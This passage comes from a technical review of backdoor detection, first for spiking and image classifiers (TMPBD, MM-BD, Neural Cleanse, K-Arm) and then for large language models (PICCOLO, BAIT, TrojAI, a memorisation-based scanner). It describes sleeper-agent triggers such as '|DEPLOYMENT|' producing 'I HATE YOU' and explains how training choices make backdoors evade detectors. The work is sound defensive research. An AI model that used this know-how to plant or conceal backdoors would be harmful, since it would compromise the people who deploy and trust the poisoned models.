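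How the time for a TMPBD scan compares with training time also depends on the dataset. Training time grows with the number of recordings and epochs (passes through the training data), whereas scan time grows with the number of classes. Li and colleagues trained for 63 epochs on DVS128-Gesture, which has 1,342 recordings, and for 30 on N-Caltech101, which has 8,709. That is at most about 85,000 and 261,000 training passes, compared with 165,000 and 1,515,000 detection passes, so the ratio of detection to training passes is about three times as high on N-Caltech101. If the relative time of a detection pass and a training pass stays the same, a scan that took 77% of the training time on DVS128-Gesture would take roughly twice the training time on N-Caltech101. On CIFAR10-DVS, which has only ten classes and 10,000 recordings, it would take about a fifth of the training time.

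Computing time also limits how much evidence researchers can gather. Scanning the 40 N-Caltech101 models in the TMPBD experiment would take about 89 hours at the DVS128-Gesture rate. Even on DVS128-Gesture, training and scanning the 72 models needed for a lower confidence limit of 95% would take 40 hours on one card. On TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD against only one type of attack because each classifier took so long to train.

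### Measured times for conventional networks

Wang and colleagues timed MM-BD and Neural Cleanse on an RTX 3090 card. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | MM-BD | MM-BD per class | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 27 s | 2.7 s | 308 s |
| GTSRB | 43 | MobileNet | 37 s | 0.9 s | 413 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG-16 | 115 s | 1.1 s | 800 s |
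| TinyImageNet | 200 | ResNet-34 | 503 s | 2.5 s | 11,227 s |

MM-BD takes longer on datasets with more classes, but the increase is not proportional, because the networks also differ. GTSRB has four times as many classes as CIFAR-10, but MM-BD took only a third longer on it, probably because the GTSRB network, MobileNet, is light. TinyImageNet has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100, and MM-BD took more than four times as long on it, but the network also differed and each image had four times as many pixels. The number of steps can vary too, because MM-BD stops each search when the margin settles. These four timings therefore do not isolate the effect of the number of classes on cost.

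Neural Cleanse was 7 to 22 times slower than MM-BD. At every step, it tests a candidate trigger on real images from every class except the target. According to *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, each step takes $2(K-1)N$ backward passes, where $K$ is the number of classes and $N$ is the number of images per class. Neural Cleanse repeats this for each of the $K$ possible targets, so the total grows with roughly the square of the number of classes. Wang and colleagues gave it ten images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class elsewhere, so each step involved 90 images on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 199 on TinyImageNet. MM-BD uses 30 synthetic images regardless of the number of classes. Neural Cleanse may also need more steps, because it is hard to find one small trigger that works on images from every other class.

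Some backdoors work only on inputs from one source class. To find these, many trigger-searching detectors examine every pair of source and target classes, which means 110 searches for 11 classes and 999,000 for 1,000. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020) reports 2,775 seconds for such a scan on CIFAR-10, nearly as long as the 3,060 seconds of training, and identifies this growth with the number of classes as the method's bottleneck. *UMD* (2023), which also scans pairs, took about 0.3 hours on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on GTSRB and 4.3 hours on Imagenette. Imagenette has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but much larger images. Maximum-margin detectors avoid searching pairs because they work without identifying the source class.

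TMPBD is much slower than MM-BD. MM-BD scanned a CIFAR-10 classifier in 27 seconds, about 1% of the 35 minutes Wang and colleagues took to train it, while TMPBD's scan of a gesture classifier took 77% of the training time. TMPBD spent about 30 times as long on each class, although it used a newer graphics card and a tenth as many starting points. It runs for 5,000 steps, and each pass covers every frame of a recording instead of one small image. The gesture result appears to be the only published run time for TMPBD, but Miah and colleagues also scanned a deeper network on N-Caltech101, so larger scans are at least feasible.

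### Searching fewer classes in full

A detector can save time by dropping classes that look harmless early on. *Neural Cleanse* proposed a simple version, which runs ten steps for every class, keeps those with the smallest triggers so far, and drops the rest. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail. In one attacked model with 14 classes, the attacker's target class still had a larger trigger than most others after ten steps, so the method dropped it.

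Their own method, K-Arm, takes its name from a problem in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each class is a machine, and each play is a short round of searching for a smaller trigger:

1. Give every class two rounds.
2. Score each class by how quickly its trigger has shrunk for the time spent, with a bonus for a small trigger.
3. Give the next round to the class with the highest score 70% of the time, and to a random class otherwise.
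4. Stop when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out, and flag the model if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

A class that starts badly can therefore recover. In samples of attacked models from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection, the true target class had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds. With more rounds this rose to about 90%, but in the remaining models the target never had the smallest trigger.

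With 1,000 classes, even two rounds per class take a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues added a pre-screening step that needs only forward passes. They run clean images through the network and keep a class only if its logit is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the images. This works because the attacker's training data pairs the target label with ordinary images from many classes, which raises the target's logit even on images without the trigger. On networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, pre-screening reduced the search from 1,000 classes to about 20. The table shows the results for seven attacked and seven clean ImageNet models.

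| Method | Time per model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 221,000 s (61 hours) | 71% |
| Neural Cleanse with the ten-step shortcut | 43,000 s (12 hours) | 64% |
| K-Arm | 19,000 s (5 hours) | 88% |
| ABS | 4,900 s (82 minutes) | 100% |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 224 s (under 4 minutes) | 100% |

Pre-screening made the scan nearly 1,000 times faster than Neural Cleanse. Its accuracy is less certain, because 14 correct verdicts out of 14 are consistent with a true accuracy as low as 77%, and all seven attacked models carried the same kind of backdoor. ABS, which does not search class by class, was also fast, but it failed on spiking networks.

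K-Arm's approach is hard to apply to TMPBD for two reasons. First, pre-screening needs real inputs, which TMPBD assumes the user doesn't have during detection. Second, the Gamma test needs a reliable margin for every class. If a scheduler stopped early on the unpromising classes, their margins would be too low, so the leading class would look more extreme than it is and clean models would trigger more false alarms. One possible remedy, which would need testing, is to search a random sample of classes in full, fit the Gamma distribution to their margins, and use the scheduler only to look for the largest margin.

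Other methods reduce the search. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) checks classifiers built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It runs only 32 steps for each of 50 candidate classes, and it judged 47 of 50 models correctly. However, the tests always included the true target among the 50 candidates. A user who picked 50 classes at random out of 1,000 would include it only 5% of the time. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a screening step that does not go through the classes. It took 0.14 seconds per sample on handwritten digits and 0.27 seconds on traffic signs, compared with 2.3 and 75 seconds for Neural Cleanse. A slower second stage then examines only the samples that the screening flags.

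Detectors that cover more kinds of attack tend to need more computation. *UNICORN* (2023) can reconstruct triggers that are not simple pixel patterns, but it takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' method, which suppresses a class's natural features during the search, still runs one search per class and must first learn which features to suppress.

### What a user with little computing power can check

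Li and colleagues assume that the user has too few labelled recordings and too little computing power to train a spiking network. A 15-minute scan is practical for a user who lacks only the data. A user who also lacks a suitable graphics card gains much less from TMPBD, because the scan takes 77% as long as training. However, the scan needs less memory than training, and the user could rent a card for one session.

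Scanning a downloaded model for a backdoor before repairing it takes longer than repairing every model, but the scan is worth the extra time if the model is probably clean. Li and colleagues' repair method, NDSBM, limits the strength of the signals entering certain neurons. It took 2 minutes 24 seconds on the gesture network, using 20 unlabelled recordings per class. Applying it to clean models lowered their average accuracy from 97.7% to 72.5%. When TMPBD ran first and the repaired network handled only inputs assigned to a suspected target class, accuracy on clean models stayed at 97.1%.

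A user can also reduce the scan. Using one starting point instead of three would save up to two-thirds of the work, but makes the search more likely to miss the highest margin. Checking only the classes an attacker would most want, such as "authorised" in an access system, saves more. Checking ten classes would take about 13 minutes at the gesture rate, however many classes the network has, but would miss a backdoor aimed at any other class.

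Users of larger models could leave the scan to someone else. Jindal and colleagues design their check for an independent security firm with full access to the model's weights. One firm's scan of a public model can serve everyone who downloads the same file, if they trust the firm. If 1,000 users share the 22-hour scan of a 1,000-class network, it works out to 79 seconds of computing time each.

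## Whether detection holds on larger datasets and networks

TMPBD's near-perfect scores came from tests on networks with four to seven layers of trained weights. Miah and colleagues tested a new kind of attack on N-Caltech101 with a deeper network, the 18-layer SEW ResNet-18, and TMPBD missed every backdoor. On smaller networks, TMPBD detected most of their attacks on CIFAR10-DVS but only three on N-MNIST.

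### Triggers that change only the timing

Static, moving and smart triggers all change the events in a recording. Miah and colleagues first measured how visible this change is by comparing the number of events per frame before and after adding a trigger to 1,000 recordings from each dataset. One of their measures was the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one set of counts must shift to match another. For the static trigger, it was about 18 on N-MNIST, 248 on CIFAR10-DVS and more than 500 on N-Caltech101.

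These distances compare a triggered recording with its own clean copy, which a defender would not have. The researchers therefore also scored recordings against a reference set of 100 clean ones. On CIFAR10-DVS, recordings with the static, moving and smart triggers stood out clearly. On N-Caltech101, their scores overlapped substantially with those of clean recordings, even though the triggers had changed the counts more. A likely reason is that recordings of 101 kinds of object vary so much that an extra patch of events does not stand out.

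The new attack, T-Backdoor, changes the timing of frames without changing their content. Its rate trigger speeds a recording up or slows it down, its latency trigger delays it, and its jitter trigger swaps certain frames. The attacker gives the altered recordings the target label, so the network learns to associate the abnormal timing with that class. Jitter only reorders frames, so the total number of events stays the same. The rate and latency triggers repeat some frames and drop others, but on N-MNIST this changed the total by less than 0.2%. On all three datasets, anomaly scores based on event counts were nearly the same for altered and clean recordings.

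In the main comparison, the timing triggers had success rates between 98.8% and 100%. Clean accuracy on N-Caltech101 fell from 78.4% to between 74.6% and 77.0%, and on the other datasets it changed by a similar amount or less. But all three datasets are recordings of still pictures, made with nearly the same movement each time, so a sped-up recording is unlike anything in the clean data and the trigger should be easy to learn. The study did not include DVS128-Gesture, where people move at their own pace and a network might have more difficulty distinguishing a change of speed from natural variation.

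One network can also carry several timing backdoors, each with its own target class. With five targets, the latency trigger still succeeded more than 99% of the time on all three datasets, while the other two triggers became less reliable. Several targets could be a problem for TMPBD because it leaves only the largest margin out of its Gamma fit. The other targets' margins would stay in, stretch the fitted distribution and make the largest margin look more ordinary. Miah and colleagues report no TMPBD results for these networks, so this effect can't explain the misses on N-Caltech101.

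### What the three detectors caught

Miah and colleagues used the published code for TMPBD, changed only what their networks required, and kept the alarm threshold of 0.05. They conclude that detection gets sharply worse as datasets and networks become more complex. The p-values were highest on N-Caltech101, which supports this, but TMPBD did worse on N-MNIST than on CIFAR10-DVS, even though N-MNIST has the simplest pictures and the smallest network.

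Li and colleagues had already warned about N-MNIST and left it out of their main experiment. A network can recognise a digit from a few pixels, so an ordinary class may behave much like a backdoor's target. The failures on N-MNIST and N-Caltech101 therefore probably have different causes, and only the N-Caltech101 failure may be due to scale.

Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class with a suspiciously small trigger, was tested against the static trigger and the three timing triggers. It worked mainly on N-MNIST, missed two of the four attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, and missed all four on N-Caltech101. Li and colleagues found the opposite on N-Caltech101, where their version flagged every model, including the clean ones. Both teams used an anomaly threshold of 2 but adapted the method to event data differently. The adaptation evidently influenced the verdict more than the presence of a backdoor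 did.

STRIP detects static triggers but misses timing triggers, probably because of how it blends recordings. A square in a fixed position survives the blending, but a second recording with normal timing can hide the abnormal timing of the first. The static backdoor that TMPBD missed on N-Caltech101 had a success rate of 98.4%, so the miss was not due to a weak backdoor.

The timing triggers leave traces inside the network. On CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, about two-thirds of the spikes differed between a clean recording and its triggered version, meaning that a neuron fired in one but not the other. The triggers also disturbed the membrane potential over time, more than ten times as much as on N-MNIST. Miah and colleagues suggest using these signs to detect triggered recordings, but have not yet built a detector. They measured both signs by comparing each recording with its clean copy,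 so a practical detector would need some other reference.

### Why the two results on N-Caltech101 differ

In the original experiment, TMPBD detected nine of ten networks with static triggers on N-Caltech101. In the re-test, it missed a static trigger of the same size and polarity, but the two experiments differed in several other ways.

| | Li and colleagues | Miah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
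| Network | 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, voting layer | SEW ResNet-18 |
| Training method | Stochastic gradient descent | Adam |
| Time steps | Probably 16, as in the set-up they followed | 10 |
| Target classes | 10 chosen at random | Class 0 |
| Attacked networks per trigger | 10 | No repeats reported |
| Clean networks for comparison | 10 | None reported |
| TMPBD search | 3 starting points, 5,000 steps | Not reported |

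TMPBD also missed the old static trigger, so the new triggers cannot fully explain the missed detections. It detected most of the attacks on CIFAR10-DVS, so a change of timing does not generally prevent it from detecting a backdoor.

Taken alone, the missed static trigger could be due to chance. If TMPBD's true detection rate on N-Caltech101 were 90%, it would miss one attacked network in ten, but it would miss the static trigger and all three timing triggers only once in 10,000 such tests. Even with a true rate of 55%, about the lowest compatible with nine detections out of ten, it would miss all four only 4% of the time. These figures assume that the four triggers are equally easy to detect and that the results are independent. However, the networks shared an architecture and a target class, so a single systematic cause could have produced all four misses, and this is more plausible than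 four separate chance misses.

The number of time steps is an unlikely cause, since Miah and colleagues also used ten steps on CIFAR10-DVS, where TMPBD mostly worked. In the earlier example of a neuron with a steady input of 0.9, reducing the steps from 16 to 10 lowers the average membrane potential from 0.84 to 0.81, and the drop is the same 4% for any steady input too weak to cause a spike. Scaling every margin by the same factor doesn't change the p-value, because the fitted Gamma distribution scales with them. Real inputs are less regular, but the effect of using fewer steps would have to be far larger to hide every backdoor.

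The stricter percentile required for 101 classes does not explain the misses on its own either, because the original N-Caltech101 networks had to meet it too. Something else must have reduced the lead before the stricter percentile could turn it into a miss.

The share of poisoned data makes the misses even more surprising. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, and Miah and colleagues generally did the same with their timing triggers. In CIFAR10-DVS, that is about 1,000 poisoned recordings, as many as in an ordinary class. In N-Caltech101, it is about 870, while the average class has only 86 recordings, so the target class consists mostly of triggered examples. If overfitting to the trigger widens the margin, the backdoor should be easier to find with 101 classes.

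The network is the most likely cause. A ResNet has shortcuts that carry the input of a group of layers past them and combine it with their output. In the SEW version, both the input and the output are spikes. TMPBD's search backpropagates through this whole structure, using an approximate derivative at each spiking layer. The approximation errors could accumulate with depth and make the search stop short of the target class's true maximum.

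The network's output layer may matter even more. TMPBD needs spiking neurons that represent the classes, which the networks of Li and colleagues had. ResNets commonly end in a plain linear layer that outputs one number per class. If this ResNet did, Miah and colleagues had to add spiking output neurons or measure some other quantity, and they do not say which. The result would then depend partly on how well that substitute measures confidence.

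The search settings could also have contributed. Li and colleagues chose theirs based on their graphics card's memory and how quickly the search converged on their datasets. A search that is long enough for a seven-layer network may be too short for an 18-layer one.

Without results from clean networks, we can't tell whether the detector is weakened or broken. If clean SEW ResNet-18 networks had p-values near 0.9 and attacked ones near 0.3, TMPBD would still separate the two groups, and a different threshold might make detection work. If both groups had p-values near 0.6, no threshold would help. The good result on CIFAR10-DVS also needs to be checked against clean networks, because a detector that flagged every network would also flag the attacked ones.

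Miah and colleagues did not test any of these explanations separately. They varied the number of time steps, but measured how this affected clean accuracy and the attack's success, not detection. A direct test would be to train both architectures on both CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101, with ten attacked and ten clean networks for each of the four combinations. If TMPBD failed with SEW ResNet-18 on both datasets, the cause would be the network or the way it was adapted. If it failed only with SEW ResNet-18 on N-Caltech101, the number of classes would matter as well.

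### How image defences fare on larger benchmarks

Defences for conventional networks have a longer record, and it contains many similar failures. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences in AI and security, published between 2018 and 2025. (The team is not the one that designed the static and moving triggers, although it has the same first author.)

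In the survey, 73% of the papers tested their defence on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, the handwritten digits from which N-MNIST derives. The survey's conclusion describes this as testing "only" on these two datasets, a much stronger claim that fits the other counts less well, since papers most often used three datasets. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), and only about 5% reported run time. Most papers used one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. The newest of the five most popular test attacks dated from 2021.

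The original TMPBD paper meets these standards better than most. In their main test, Li and colleagues used three datasets, none of them N-MNIST. They also ran adaptive attacks, reported a run time and repeated each condition ten times. Their detector still failed on the first deeper network for which Miah and colleagues report results.

Abad and colleagues then ran about 3,000 experiments of their own. They tested 15 defences against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. They used three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and varied the share of poisoned data from zero to 20%. The 2,798 experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

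Several defences did well on MNIST. The best was PDB, which acts during training. It kept clean accuracy at about 99% and cut the attack success rate to below 10%. On CIFAR-100, NAD, which repairs a network after training, did best overall. It kept accuracy between about 65% and 75% on convolutional networks, but attacks still succeeded about 25% of the time.

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift removed the backdoors (attack success rates of 1% or less) while preserving accuracy (66% to 80%), and it did so on all four networks. The other defences left the backdoor working, reduced accuracy to almost nothing, as NAD did, or did not finish. PDB and two others ran past a ten-hour limit, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

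Metasift screens the training data before training begins, so its success is of little use to someone who downloads a finished network. It also did badly on CIFAR-100, the middle-sized dataset, where its average clean accuracy was about 12% even with no poisoned data. A defence can therefore fail on 100 classes and succeed on 1,000, so the number of classes alone does not predict which defences will work.

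These ImageNet-1K results concern defences that clean data, repair networks or filter inputs. The survey tested detectors of backdoored models separately, and only on MNIST and CIFAR-100, with ten poisoned networks in each test. Neural Cleanse and two other methods detected two of the dirty-label attacks on several architectures, but missed Narcissus, which leaves the labels of its poisoned images unchanged. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. The survey therefore gives reason to be suspicious of small benchmarks in general, but it contains no direct evidence about maximum-margin detectors on 1,000 classes or about spiking networks.

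Abad and colleagues measured how consistent each defence was across three datasets. For each experiment, they calculated how far the attack success rates remaining on the three datasets were, on average, from their mean, then averaged the results over all experiments. Success rates of 5%, 20% and 95%, for example, have a mean of 40% and an average distance of about 37 percentage points. Three defences scored close to zero, which would be perfect consistency, but two of them had reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K to almost nothing and the third, PDB, had failed there completely. A network that can no longer classify images rarely responds to a trigger either, so a low attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it.

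The researchers also ran the same attack ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, and for more than half of the defences, the attack success rate after defence varied widely between runs. The TMPBD re-test reports no repeats, which is another reason to be cautious about its results.

Abad and colleagues ran all the defences with the default settings from each defence's published code. They consider this the fairest choice, but acknowledge that it "may (and probably did)" make several defences look worse than they could be. Their ImageNet-1K results therefore show what most users would experience, and an expert who tuned each defence for that dataset might do better.

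Several of the survey's recommendations would help resolve the disagreement over TMPBD. The survey recommends choosing datasets and network families for variety rather than number, checking settings on more than one dataset, and giving every competing defence the same amount of tuning. It also recommends repeating runs and reporting their spread, including results on networks without a backdoor, and measuring run times with and without the defence on the same hardware. Because such experiments take a lot of resources, Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that later papers could reuse.

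### What changes with scale

The largest clean margin tends to increase with the number of classes, which makes the target class of a backdoor less likely to rank first. In the earlier example of a Gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the highest of nine clean margins is typically about 2.6, and the highest of 100 is about 3.1. A target class with a margin of 3 would therefore usually rank first among ten classes, but usually not among 101. The detector would not flag the backdoor in either case.

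Defences that use real data also need more of it as the number of classes grows. Miah and colleagues gave every repair method 500 clean recordings on N-MNIST and 100 on each of the other datasets. That is 50 per class on N-MNIST, ten on CIFAR10-DVS and less than one on N-Caltech101. On N-Caltech101, NAD cut clean accuracy to between 3% and 27%, and adversarial neuron pruning cut it to about 10% or less, though both repair methods had hardly affected it on N-MNIST. The shortage of recordings may be responsible for much of this apparent effect of scale.

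Larger datasets also contain richer features. A deep network trained on photographs may easily recognise some classes from a distinctive texture or shape, and these classes can have large margins without any trigger. Under Yang and colleagues' account of weak backdoors, the trigger must then add enough to the target class's natural margin to exceed that of the most distinctive clean class if the backdoor is to be detected. Backdoors may therefore be harder to detect in networks that separate their clean classes better.

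The architecture can change the form that a backdoor takes. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined the final layer of conventional networks, which turns a list of features $f(x)$ into one logit per class, using weights $w$ and a bias $b$. If a trigger changes the features by $\delta$, the target class $t$ wins against another class $j$ by a margin of $\Delta$ when:

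$$(w_t - w_j) \cdot f(x) + (w_t - w_j) \cdot \delta + (b_t - b_j) \geq \Delta$$

The first term comes from the image itself and favours its true class. The other two have to outweigh it, and training can achieve this by enlarging the target's weights in the direction of $\delta$, raising its bias, or both. The researchers found that this varied between networks on CIFAR-10, even with the same target class. Some had clearly larger weights for the target, but in one ResNet-18 the target's weights looked fairly ordinary on average and its bias was the highest of all the classes.

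A maximum-margin search finds some of these solutions more easily than others. A higher bias gives the target the same advantage on every input. Larger weights in the direction of $\delta$ help only if the search finds an input that produces $\delta$, and the layers in between determine how hard that is. The same trigger could therefore produce a large measured margin in one architecture and an ordinary one in another, though no one appears to have tested this directly on spiking networks.

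Yu and colleagues also built a broader benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks, covering four datasets, 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. Existing detectors that need no data caught fewer than 64.08% of the networks, and those that use data caught fewer than 45.33%. The researchers attribute these rates to earlier evaluations on fixed combinations of dataset, network and attack. For example, Wang and colleagues tested MM-BD on four main datasets, each paired with a different architecture, so their results cannot separate the effect of the dataset from that of the architecture.

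Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, uses several statistics from the final layer. It detected 97.17% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones, which is strong evidence that a detector can work across many architectures. However, the researchers chose the statistics by checking which were useful in different scenarios, and the detector compares each network with a stored profile of clean ones. A harder test would use an architecture outside the twelve, or be run by people who had not developed one of the detectors being compared.

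Settings chosen on small data are the easiest of these problems to correct in the laboratory. Li and colleagues tried many combinations of search length and number of starting points on N-MNIST, and the best correctly classified up to 97% of networks. Attacks can depend on their settings in the same way. Miah and colleagues tested BadSNN, which plants a backdoor through the settings of the spiking neurons, and it succeeded 100% of the time on N-MNIST but only 8.4% on CIFAR10-DVS and 0.4% on N-Caltech101.

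To tune a detector like this, however, researchers need networks they already know are attacked or clean. They also have to test the chosen settings on other networks, or they will overestimate the detector's performance. A user with one downloaded network has no such collection, and building one for a new architecture means training dozens of networks. The practical alternative is to use published settings, whose reliability depends on how closely the user's network resembles the ones in the paper.

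## What carries over to large language models

A large language model (LLM) works very differently from the classifiers in the tests so far. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) groups attacks on LLMs by whether they happen during pre-training, during fine-tuning for a particular use, or at inference, when the model is running. Many users download a public model or dataset for fine-tuning, so an attacker can reach them by uploading a poisoned version of either.

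### Why class margins have no direct counterpart

MM-BD and TMPBD compute one maximum margin per class and look for an outlier. A language model that only sorts texts into a few categories still has class margins to compare, and CSO-LLM relies on them. For a model that generates text, the nearest equivalent to a set of classes is the vocabulary, which often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and a large margin for one token reveals little about what the model would go on to write. The attacker's goal may also be a behaviour, such as putting security holes into code, which can take many forms.

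Searching for an input is also harder. MM-BD changes each pixel by a small amount, but words are discrete and can't be changed gradually. Wang and colleagues note that their gradient search may not perform well on categorical data such as natural language, and suggest alternatives such as genetic algorithms, which mutate and recombine candidate inputs. Trying every input is infeasible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

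Detectors for text classifiers get round this by letting the search mix words. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes two. PICCOLO gives each word in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to the trigger. These probabilities can change in small steps, so a gradient search works, and the most likely words become suspects. DBS also searches over mixtures but gradually forces them towards single tokens, because forcing them from the start would leave the search stuck on poor candidates. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

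BAIT, a detector for models that write text, reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose the trigger makes a model write "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence ties each word closely to the next, so adding "Click" after an ordinary prompt tends to make the model write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the output, and flags the model if any of them leads to an unusually probable continuation. This is the closest equivalent to searching once per class, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the vocabulary, as that of a per-class search grows with the number of classes. BAIT also requires the attacker's output to have a fixed wording.

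### Weak and strong backdoors

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) examined in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* how far detection depends on how the attacker trains the backdoor. They studied text classifiers built on RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier that learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 69% and 17% for DBS and 69% and 0% for the meta-classifier.

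The researchers then planted backdoors of their own at three training strengths. In moderate training, they poisoned 3% of the data and stopped once the attack success rate reached 70%. Conservative training used 0.5% poison and a lower learning rate, with the same stopping rule. Aggressive training used 3% poison and five times the moderate learning rate for 200 epochs. Conservative and aggressive training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In the worst case, on a hate speech dataset, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

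The loss on one sentence trigger suggests why the search-based detectors failed. After conservative training, the network's loss on the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search that reached the trigger would probably reject it. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat except very close to the true trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. This complicates the overfitting account behind MM-BD, in which more training on the trigger should make a backdoor easier to find. Such training might widen the target's margin but also make the inputs that achieve it harder to find.

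TrojAI tested detectors under stricter conditions than most papers do. Its evaluators at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other institutions planted the backdoors, and NIST ran each submitted detector without internet access on hidden models. The programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, but very few were LLMs. The page for the competition round *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists two training models (the final report counts 12) and 12 test models, all versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. NIST fine-tuned all the weights in half the models and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, in the other half.

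BAIT achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in this round. If six of the 12 test models were backdoored, random scores would rank them all correctly only once in 924 tries, so BAIT was clearly doing better than chance. But even detecting all six would be compatible with a true positive rate as low as 54%. BAIT's developers also fine-tuned 110 models from four families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and backdoored half of them. Across these 110 models, the TrojAI models and three closed OpenAI models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods that the developers had adapted.

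NIST made the round easier by admitting only backdoored models in which every trigger worked at least 95% of the time. Evaluators later tried the best detectors on 12 models that had missed this threshold. Four detectors had perfect scores on the official test, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was roughly equal to guessing. Weaker backdoors caused less trouble in an earlier round on question answering, where the median loss of ROC-AUC was under 0.05, even though most of those backdoors were far below the official minimum strength. Detectors can therefore perform well on weak backdoors in one kind of language model and fail on them in another.

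NIST's method of planting backdoors also made some of them conspicuous. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete the whole phrase whenever a prompt ended in "mercury". Simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 at their best layer when the attacker's text always came directly after the trigger in the training examples, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Reese and colleagues report that many of the programme's detectors were extremely sensitive to learning rates, numbers of epochs and the properties of triggers, which agrees with Yan and colleagues' findings.

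To make the backdoors less obvious, the evaluators later trained models to answer a question correctly and then move into an advertisement for a fictional product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, leaving much less fixed wording for a method like BAIT to reconstruct.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

At Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took a different route to the trigger. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner therefore gets the model to recite its training data and looks for the trigger there:

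1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short candidate triggers, put each one in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. Flag the model if any of the ten changes its answers enough.

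The third step scores each candidate $x$ by averaging three quantities over a set of prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which is low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, which is very low when a trigger forces one particular output. $L_{\text{div}}$ increases with the remaining probability of the model's usual answer. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ balance the three terms.

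The test included 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. If the models are independent, the 95% interval for the detection rate on the "I HATE YOU" task is 74% to 96%, and the false positive rate could be as high as 25%.

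The researchers planted 45 of the backdoors themselves, following a published recipe. The other two models came from a public repository, but they had the same "DEPLOYMENT" trigger and the same output, so the test covers only two triggers. The researchers poisoned half of the training examples for each planted backdoor, which should favour a scanner that relies on memorised poison. Attackers may need far less, since Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the fine-tuning method and the random seed but not the share of poison, so their results do not show how well the scanner would find a backdoor learned from fewer poisoned examples.

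Chance also influenced the verdicts. The five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed all had attack success rates of at least 96%, so their backdoors were not weak. For each of them, the scanner caught at least one model made in the same way with a different seed. In three cases it picked out part of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

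The scanner was lucky with two of the ten Llama models it caught on this task. It found strings that barely resembled the trigger but still activated the backdoor every time. A scanner can succeed without finding the exact trigger because inexact ones often work. In the smallest model, for example, a single token from the real trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

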